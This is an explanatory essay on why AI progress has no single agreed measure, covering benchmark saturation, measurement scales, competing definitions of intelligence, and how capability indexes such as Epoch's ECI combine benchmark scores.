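# Why AI progress has no simple measure, and what that means for forecasting

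## What a measure of AI progress would have to do

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the change over time in what AI systems can do. Researchers track it with test scores, indexes that combine many tests into one number, the length of the tasks AI systems can finish, and economic figures such as the share of firms that use AI. Forecasters then fit a line to one of these series and extend it. But the series have very different shapes, and there is no agreement on which one to extend.

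Three measures of AI progress changed very differently over roughly the year to September 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number for each model, which the research organisation Epoch AI computes from scores on many tests. The best model's ECI rose from 150.0 in August 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5) to 162.5 in June 2026 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5), close to the steady 14 points a year that Epoch's analysts have fitted to the leading models since September 2024. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The journalist Brian Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, gives 0.50% as the best score at the test's launch in March 2026. By early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with different software around the model. Meanwhile, the share of US firms using AI rose by a few percentage points.

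People call each of these "AI progress", and each suggests a different speed. Converting them to percentage growth doesn't help. The index grew by about 8% and the puzzle score by more than 12,000%. The arithmetic is correct, but no one can tell from either figure how much better the models became.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark, such as ARC-AGI-3, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks have scores between 0% and 100%, and these scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. They hardly move while the tasks are far too hard, climb quickly once models can solve some of them, and flatten when few remain unsolved. Epoch AI fits a curve of this shape to each benchmark in its index, and notes that near either end a wide range of capability corresponds to almost the same score. A benchmark is saturated when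 the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

ARC-AGI-1, an older relative of ARC-AGI-3, no longer separates many of the systems that do well on it. Ten entries dated between June and November 2026 share a score of 98.5% in *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs these tests. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 are both among the ten, but they score 35.00% and 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, so the tie hid a real difference. By November ARC-AGI-3 had also run out of room to show improvement. GPT-6.2 scored 100.00% on it, 0.05 percentage points more than GPT-6, and could not have gained more even if it had been an enormous advance.

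Designers respond by building a harder test, and scores start again near zero. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, The Decoder described its two predecessors as effectively saturated, while every leading model scored below 1% on the new test. A chart of the best score on the current ARC-AGI test would have dropped sharply that spring, although no model had got worse.

Anyone forecasting AI progress several years ahead wants several years of past data, if only to see whether the pace has been steady. But a single benchmark gives useful readings only between its floor and its ceiling, and the leading models crossed that range on ARC-AGI-3 in months. This is why forecasters want one long series instead of many short ones. Epoch AI introduced the ECI in October 2025 for much the same reason, saying that as individual benchmarks saturate, comparing the leading models by any single score gets harder. Jack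 Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the ECI chart more ambitiously, as one that "tries to represent all of AI progress".

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

What a forecaster may do with such a chart depends on the kind of scale on its vertical axis. Temperature is the usual illustration.

Someone who grades the weather 1 for cold, 2 for mild, 3 for warm and 4 for hot is using an ordinal scale, in which only the order of the numbers has meaning. Any other numbers that kept the order, such as 1, 5, 6 and 40, would carry the same information.

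Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which equal differences in the number stand for equal differences in the thing measured. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees is the same as the rise from 20 to 30. In Fahrenheit those three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86, so both rises are 18 degrees. But 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10, because the ratio depends on each scale's arbitrary zero point. In Fahrenheit, the ratio of the same two temperatures is 1.36.

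The Kelvin scale sets zero at the point where there is no heat left to remove. This makes it a ratio scale, which means that multiples are meaningful too. Ten degrees Celsius is about 283 kelvin and 20 degrees is about 293, so 20 degrees Celsius is around 3.5% hotter than 10.

A statement about measurements is meaningful only if it stays true under every relabelling the scale allows. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only a new unit and a new zero, $x' = ax + b$ with $a$ positive. A ratio scale allows only a new unit, $x' = ax$ with $a$ positive.

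"Which model is better?" needs nothing more than order. That already covers a lot of practical use, such as choosing which model to buy.

Asking "Is progress speeding up?" demands more of a measure, because the answer depends on comparing the gain in one period with the gain in another. Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, reports a November 2026 estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the ECI before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, a speed-up of 1.9 times (with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8). If the index is an interval scale, changing its unit or zero point doesn't affect this ratio, since both slopes change by the same factor. But if only the order of the models is secure, someone could count each point above the October 2025 level as half a point. Every model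 would keep its rank, but the slopes would become 15 and 14.5, and the speed-up would disappear. The 95% interval doesn't account for this uncertainty, because the calculation takes the units as given.

Analysts often have to choose a scale before they can ask whether AI progress is accelerating. One measure Epoch AI has used to test for acceleration is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given success rate, here 50%. Epoch first takes the logarithm of the horizon, which puts progress on a roughly straight line. Suppose four models, released a year apart, have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. Measured in hours, progress is accelerating, because the yearly gains are 1, 2 and 4, but it is steady on the logarithmic scale, where the gains are equal. Progress would accelerate on the logarithmic scale only if the doubling time shortened.

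Saying that one model is ten times better than another requires a scale with a true zero, and the ECI has none. Its makers set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes GPT-5 look 15% better. Had they chosen 30 and 50, it would look 67% better. The index's 8% growth over the year also depends on that choice, so it doesn't measure how much AI improved. A puzzle score of zero does mean no points, but it doesn't mean no ability, because a model can fail every hard puzzle and still be good at many other things.

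### From score to skill, and from skill to what people care about

Capability is a latent variable, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and instead infer it from the pattern of observed scores. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test because the index uses benchmark results as evidence of a broad underlying capability.

Drawing a useful conclusion from this sort of evidence takes two inferences, and either can fail on its own. The first is from the score to the skill that the tasks exercise, and the second is from that skill to whatever people wanted to know about.

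GPT-6 Astra's results show how hard it can be to infer a model's skill from its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model at six levels of reasoning effort under each of two harnesses. (A harness is the software that supplies a model with tools, memory and instructions during a test.) The twelve scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%. Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra scored higher with effort set to "none" (35.2%) than to "low" (17.5%). The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, and all six scores under it were above 96%. ARC Prize treats the first harness as a way to compare models under identical conditions, and the second as a way to measure how well a model does with the features its maker built for it. That seems right, but it means that a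 claim about the model's skill at ARC-AGI-3's games is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

Developers can also tune a model to a particular benchmark, so that its score overstates its skill. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation of its own index. It adds that developers may report only their flattering results, and it tries to reduce this bias by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

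The argument over Astra became heated when it turned from skill to what people care about. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might one day date the creation of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can learn and reason as humans do) to about this model. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. Both positions are consistent with every score in the table.

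Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is meant to measure, so it depends on the claim being made as much as on the test. ARC-AGI-3 looks like a very good measure of how well a model works out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. Using it as a measure of general intelligence would require evidence that skill at such games goes along with the other abilities people mean by that phrase.

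If a higher score usually means more skill, and more skill usually means more of what people care about, then the model with the higher score is probably the better choice. The size of a gain in score is a much less reliable guide to the size of the gain in value. Let the score be $s = f(c)$, where $c$ is skill, and the value to the user be $v = g(c)$. Even if both functions always rise, equal gains in $s$ match equal gains in $v$ only when $g(f^{-1}(s))$ is a straight line, and there is seldom a reason to expect one. Going from 0% to 5% success is very valuable for a system that proposes mathematical proofs to a program that checks them automatically, because a failure wastes only some computing time. The same gain is worth nothing for a system that fills prescriptions with nobody checking, which would still be dangerous at 95%.

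Even with a good unit, equal increases can have different effects. A thermometer is very reliable, but five more degrees will make a chilly room pleasant and a hot one unbearable.

### Four things a forecaster needs

A forecaster therefore needs a measure that spans many years, has units that keep their meaning, covers the abilities that matter, and predicts events.

Span is the easiest requirement to check. Judging whether the pace of progress changed in 2024 requires models from well before and well after that year, all scored on one scale. Epoch AI added an old GPT-3.5 result to extend the ECI back to March 2022 for its test of acceleration. A series that long has to link tests that few models have in common, and the way they are linked may affect its shape.

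Units are a harder requirement. CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter on defining and measuring intelligence, points out that "it moved 5" is meaningless without a unit such as metres or feet. A forecaster also needs the unit to stay the same size along the whole scale. Epoch AI says this is true of the ECI "in theory", so that a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Its analysts refit the whole index as new results come in, which can shift past values slightly, and they may also revisit the two anchor models. Changing only the anchors would be harmless, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. But the index could mislead forecasters if one part of the scale were stretched relative to another, and this is hard to detect from the data alone.

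What a measure should cover depends on what is being forecast. A measure built from coding tasks may work well for predicting progress in coding but poorly for anything else. Epoch AI warns that its broad measure, the ECI, can give a low score to a highly specialised model that is very capable in its own field. No index of benchmarks can include an ability that nobody has built a benchmark for.

The main purpose of a measure is to help predict events, and it could meet the other three requirements without doing so. Forecasters who want to know when AI will automate some kind of work need a threshold, the level of the measure that they take to mark the event. They also need an accurate estimate of the pace, because a modest disagreement about slopes can move a forecast by years. Globaia describes how forecasters used METR's November finding. METR drew on internal data and staff interviews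 as well as the two slopes, and judged overall that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put that figure into its model, and all six of its authors came to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Three writers at Scheme considered the possibility that the speed-up was only 1.2 to 1.5 times and that one bigger training run was behind the jump. In that case they put superintelligence around 2030 instead of 2027. METR's own benchmark estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models.

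Each of the three series from the year to September 2026 meets some of these requirements well and others badly. Anyone can inspect the tasks in ARC-AGI-3, but it stays useful only for months. The ECI covers years, but its makers call its units abstract. The share of firms using AI measures something that happened in the economy, but it reflects managers' decisions as well as models' abilities. Coverage is a further difficulty, because judging it requires a view about which abilities matter, and therefore about what intelligence is.

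## Why there is no agreed definition of intelligence to measure

One way to avoid choosing which abilities matter is to count every possible task. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried this in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and used what these had in common to define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned that definition into a formula, which they intended to apply to humans, dogs and any machine.

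### Universal intelligence

In this setup, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the winnings are the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

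The universal intelligence of an agent is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks each action given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
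- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.

Infinitely many environments can't all have equal weight, so some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they regard Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same numbers and continues with 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test.

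The formula gives some sensible results. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have worked scores higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every input. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say that a definition differs from a practical test. They compare intelligence to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passed them all.

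### The choice of reference machine

A bigger problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program. Any such machine can simulate any other, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. That change doesn't matter for many purposes, but $K$ is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of two bits changes a weight by a factor of four.

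Suppose there are only two environments. On one machine, the shortest programs for them are one bit and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2 and 1/8. On another machine, the lengths are reversed. Agent A does well in the first environment and agent B in the second.

| Agent | Reward in environment 1 | Reward in environment 2 | Score with weights 1/2 and 1/8 | Score with weights 1/8 and 1/2 |
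|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

Agent A's score on the first machine is $0.9 \times 1/2 + 0.2 \times 1/8 = 0.475$, nearly twice B's. On the second machine, B's score is about twice A's, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could affect rankings, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that it can be large. They took AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given machine, and imagined an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. A reference machine can give this environment a weight of 0.999 and spread the remaining 0.001 over the other environments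 in their old proportions. On that machine, this AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Switching to that machine is equivalent to adding about ten bits to the program for each of the other environments.

Leike and Hutter also proved that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, some choice of universal Turing machine brings the agent's score as close to the maximum as you like. They call the measure "entirely subjective".

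Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived. The results don't show that two sensible choices of machine would rank real AI models differently, but there is no accepted test for which machines are sensible. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to weight machines by how easily they imitate one another, which turned out to have no solution. Requiring a short translation to some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. Other critics object to favouring simple environments at all. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

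One way to compare agents without weights is to call one better only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent is better than another by this test across all computable environments, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes a rival's. Anyone who counts every possible task therefore has to decide how much each one matters, and in the formula the reference machine sets those weights.

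### Chollet's definition

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the search for a single absolute scale is a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so it makes sense to call someone fit in general. But the fittest athlete would be helpless on Venus, and fitness is general only across the things human bodies do. Chollet thinks human intelligence is also general only within a limited range. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He concludes that a measure of intelligence has to start by specifying a range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one researchers can meaningfully assess at present.

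Within that range, Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (the practice or data it received) and how much the new tasks differ from those it has seen before.

Two programs might reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. Measured by a list of skills, they would score the same. Chollet's definition rates the first program higher, provided that its programmers didn't give it strategies for the game. He calls skill "merely the crystallized output of the process of intelligence" and argues that developers can produce almost any level of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data.

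A test of intelligence in this sense should use tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, and that rely only on knowledge humans are born with, such as that objects persist when out of sight. That rules out words and even arrows, because people learn them. Chollet's ARC puzzles, the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3, follow these principles.

Legg and Hutter reject efficiency as part of the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, no one would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. This disagreement with Chollet is narrower than it looks, because their example concerns efficient use of brain tissue, while Chollet cares about efficient use of experience. Legg and Hutter also point out that their own measure rewards agents for learning quickly from data. The two sides still differ over built-in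 knowledge. Legg and Hutter's measure gives full credit to an agent that starts out knowing the answers, while Chollet's gives it very little.

Which definition is more useful depends on the question. A tax office that wants software to check this year's returns has little reason to care how many examples the software trained on, but it should care a lot if the tax code is about to change. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, seems right to treat fast learning as one manifestation of intelligence and to doubt that intelligence is nothing more than that.

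### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this measurable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. It selects ten abilities and gives each one 10% of the total score.

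| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

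A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, because the assessed version of GPT-4 could handle neither images nor sound. The score for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them, stayed at zero.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage gets nine points for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total is an ordinary average and proposes replacing it with a measure based on coherence between abilities.

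The same test results can show a large improvement or none, depending on which abilities are counted and how their scores are combined. Someone who counted only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would find that the score rose from 60% to 97%. Someone who thought a complete failure in any ability should make the total zero could multiply the ten scores together, and would find no progress, because both models scored zero in at least one ability.

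Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a model with a total of 90% and no memory storage would be functionally impaired. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits badly with adding up the scores, because high scores in a sum can make up for low ones. They recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

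GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability in the full list, so no positive weights could put GPT-4 ahead, though the size of the improvement still depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter's proof rules out such a result across all possible environments, but it can happen on a short list of tasks.

The list of abilities also involved choices. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a standard version of the human theory has sixteen broad abilities, of which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. They wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. That limit makes sense for software, but someone forecasting robots would want to include those abilities.

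Legg and Hutter had a more basic doubt about giving human tests to machines. Psychologists can assume that a person who does well on an IQ test can do more than answer IQ questions, but a computer might have only tricks for answering them and be close to useless at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues try to guard against this by specifying tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, and by advising testers to reword questions that a model may have seen. The drawback is that people do the grading by hand and may reach different totals. The 2026 paper on coevolution still takes its scores from the original 2025 table.

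*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also lists ten abilities, but its list differs from that of Hendrycks and colleagues. It treats social cognition as a separate ability, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it across several others. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a 10% weight, but Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, partly because it depends on hardware. They would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, then report the percentage of those adults that a system beats on each ability.

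Legg co-wrote the paper, although he and Hutter had argued in 2007 that scores relative to a human group would suit machines badly, since some machines might be many orders of magnitude better than others. Percentiles do have that weakness, because they can't distinguish between systems that beat everyone in the sample. But researchers can measure percentiles, unlike universal intelligence, which no one can compute.

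So far, Burnell and colleagues have illustrated their method only with hypothetical systems. They say existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public competition to build the missing tests.

### The case against a single goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the term "AGI" gives a false impression of agreement about what researchers are trying to build. It also compares intelligence to health and well-being, concepts that partly involve judgments about what is good for people. On this view, a definition presented as purely technical hides a choice about values. Universal intelligence is one of the paper's examples, and Leike and Hutter's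 mathematics supports the point, because the rankings from this neutral-looking formula depend on a choice that nothing in the formula justifies.

They also object to definitions based on economic value, such as OpenAI's standard of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", because these reduce social and scientific questions to money. They doubt that ARC does more good than harm, given how much attention goes to whoever leads its leaderboard. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of one.

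This is good advice for anyone choosing what to measure. A forecast that AI will match radiologists at reading chest scans is much easier to check than a forecast of AGI. But having many goals doesn't settle how to weight them. A government deciding whether AI progress as a whole calls for new rules still has to judge how much weight to give improved coding relative to unchanged memory. Publishing the weights at least lets critics see that judgment and change it, as Reynolds did.

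More evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Testers can find out whether a model remembers a story the next day, how much practice it needed to learn a game, or whether it can do a particular job without lasting memory. Researchers also use factor analysis to study whether abilities rise and fall together across models. But no experiment can show whether touch belongs on the list, whether the right comparison is a well-educated adult or a typical one, or whether built-in knowledge deserves credit. Deciding how much weight to give memory involves both kinds of question, because evidence can show how badly forgetting hurts an AI legal assistant but not how much legal work should count in a measure of intelligence.

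### Measuring before defining

Legg and Veness say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the field will lack reliable ways to measure progress until it has a more precise definition of intelligence. The best reply is that people used thermometers for about two centuries before physicists had a satisfactory theory of what the instruments measured.

In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists learned to measure temperature. The earliest instruments showed only that one thing was warmer than another. To put numbers on the scale, scientists needed fixed points, and it took a lot of work to make even the boiling point of water repeatable. They then faced a circular problem. A mercury thermometer is accurate between freezing and boiling only if mercury expands evenly with temperature, and checking that seems to require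 a thermometer already known to be accurate. Mercury and alcohol thermometers that agreed at both fixed points could differ by several degrees in between.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress without a definition of temperature by testing whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how he built them. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature using the theory of heat engines, and physicists could use his definition to correct the older instruments. Chang calls this process, in which scientists use an imperfect standard to build a better one that then corrects the first, epistemic iteration.

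AI researchers could do the same for a narrow ability such as long-term memory. Two teams could independently build tests of it, then check whether the results agree on the size of the gaps between models as well as their ranking. If they don't, at least one test measures memory poorly, and the teams can learn this without agreeing on how to define memory.

The analogy with temperature is weaker for intelligence as a whole. Water freezes at the same temperature in every laboratory, but the fixed points of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are two models that Epoch AI picked and may replace. A human baseline is steadier, though it depends on who takes the test.

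Thermometers also seldom disagreed about which of two things was hotter. A water thermometer would be an exception, because water contracts as it warms from 0 to 4 degrees Celsius, so the reading would fall when it should rise. Physicists could tell that water was at fault because the other thermometers agreed with each other. When two definitions of intelligence rank agents A and B differently, neither is necessarily wrong, because they may measure different things that people value. A better theory of learning might explain why some systems pick up new skills quickly, and so give Chollet's definition a firmer unit, but it couldn't determine how much weight an ear for music should get relative to skill at mathematics.

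## How many benchmark scores are combined into one number

Anyone who builds a capability index, such as the ECI, has to decide how much each ability counts, even if people disagree about what intelligence is. They can set the weights by hand, compare models in pairs, or try to infer each benchmark's difficulty from the scores.

### Weighted averages

The simplest method is to pick some benchmarks, weight their scores and add them up. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this for its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine benchmarks for version 5.0.1, in four categories that each count for a quarter of the total.

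| Category | Benchmarks and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* lists Mistral Large 4's category scores on version 5.0 of the index as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general. These average 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. If knowledge work and general counted for 30% each, and coding and science for 20% each, the same answers would score 28.1.

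New weights can also reverse two models. The scores in this table are invented.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Reading | Average with equal weights | Average if maths counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 55 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 56 | 58.7 | 61.5 |

The two sets of weights suit different users, so neither is wrong. Artificial Analysis also publishes separate indexes for fields such as law and finance. Their weights depend on how often each ability comes up in the field's real tasks, according to the company's *Capability Indexes Methodology*. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, makes up 30% of the finance index, double its share of the general one.

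Replacing a benchmark changes an index as much as reweighting does, and builders have to replace benchmarks as they saturate. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1 of its index. In September, the same model scored 50 on version 4.3 because the company had brought in harder tests, including a new edition of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models do complex work through a command line.

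Some models' scores dropped more than others, so the change also affected comparisons between models. In August, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted scores that put DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna, 53 to 52. On version 4.3, Luna leads 38 to 36. Gaps this small could be partly due to chance as well as the new tests, so they are weak evidence about which model is better. But the reversal does show that a close ranking may change when the index is updated.

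A benchmark's official weight can also be a poor guide to its influence. If every model scores between 94% and 96% on a test, that test will hardly affect the ranking, even with a weight of 30%. Individual questions differ in influence too. The Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight both to CritPt, a test of 40 hard science problems, and to accuracy on the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience, so one CritPt problem moves the index 75 times as much as one AA-Omniscience question.

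A combined score also depends on how each benchmark awards points. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks such as updating sales records, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks but no credit if the model breaks a rule. GPT-6 Astra scores 68.5% under this system, just ahead of Grok 4.6 at 66.7%. But Astra finishes every part of a task without breaking a rule only 41.6% of the time. An index could just as defensibly use this stricter figure, and its totals would be different.

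### Win rates and Elo ratings

Averaging assumes that, after any weighting, ten points on a coding test are worth the same as ten points on a reading test. Counting wins avoids this assumption. A model's win rate is the share of its match-ups with other models that it wins, and a match-up can be a benchmark on which both models have a score.

A model's win rate depends on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on the first two of three benchmarks and loses to it on the third. Models C and D are then added. Both lose to A and B on the first two benchmarks, but on the third the order from best to worst is B, C, D, A. Each model now has nine match-ups. A wins six and B wins seven, so B has overtaken A although neither model's scores have changed. A company could therefore raise its model's rank by releasing additional, mediocre models.

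Elo ratings, which come from chess, take account of how strong each opponent is. They turn the gap between two ratings into a probability of winning:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one.

Chess organisations update ratings after games because players improve and decline. A released AI model usually stays the same, so analysts can fit all the results at once with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a positive strength $s$ and assumes that A beats B with probability $s_A/(s_A + s_B)$. The Elo-style rating is then $400 \log_{10} s$ plus a constant. This doesn't solve the problem with C and D. A Bradley-Terry fit to those match-ups would also put B first, because the order follows the number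 of wins when every model meets every other equally often.

The same gap in Elo ratings always stands for the same odds of winning, but it doesn't measure how much better the winner is. If two models write identical reports except for a typo in one, careful judges will choose the clean report nearly every time, and the ratings could end up hundreds of points apart. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, a rating measures how often voters prefer a model, whatever their reasons.

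Artificial Analysis rates models on AA-Briefcase partly by having other AI models compare their work in pairs. In version 1.1 of the test, the company changed only how it calculates the ratings, using a form of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges. Artificial Analysis reports that the scores shifted but the order of the models stayed largely the same. So the gaps between the models' scores depended partly on the statistical method.

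To put these Elo ratings into a weighted average, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A gain of 200 Elo points then adds 1.5 points to the Intelligence Index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would double the effect, though the official weight would still be 15%. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style tests out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

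### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A weighted average is fair only if every model has been run on every test, and few people run 2023 models on 2026 tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare models that have no test in common, and Epoch AI uses it for the ECI. The method resembles item response theory, which is used in educational testing to estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, but it uses scores for whole benchmarks because results for individual questions often aren't available.

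The formula is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

- $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$, between 0 and 1.
- $C_m$ is the model's capability.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, or discrimination, which sets how sharply the score changes as capability changes. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a short range, and the slope is steep.
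- $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. It serves as the link function, the assumed curve that turns the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

An old test might have a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If model X scores 88% on it and model Y scores 27%, then X has a capability of 2 and Y has a capability of −1, because $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88 and $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27. The two models are therefore 3 units apart.

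X then takes a newer test, also with a slope of 1, and scores only 27%. This places X one unit below the new test's difficulty, so that difficulty must be 3. Model Z has taken only the new test and scores 88%, so its capability is 5. Z is therefore 6 units ahead of Y, although they have never taken the same test. Ho and colleagues call this method stitching benchmarks together.

The size of that lead depends on the new test's slope. If the slope were 2, the same two scores would give the test a difficulty of 2.5 and Z a capability of 3.5, so Z's lead over X would be 1.5 units instead of 3. X's result alone can't show which slope is right, so the method needs several models that have taken both tests. Ho and colleagues dropped any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

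That left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings. To fit the formula, a program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. This takes a few seconds. The program isn't given release dates or computing power, so the researchers didn't build in the steady rise in capability over time that appears in the results.

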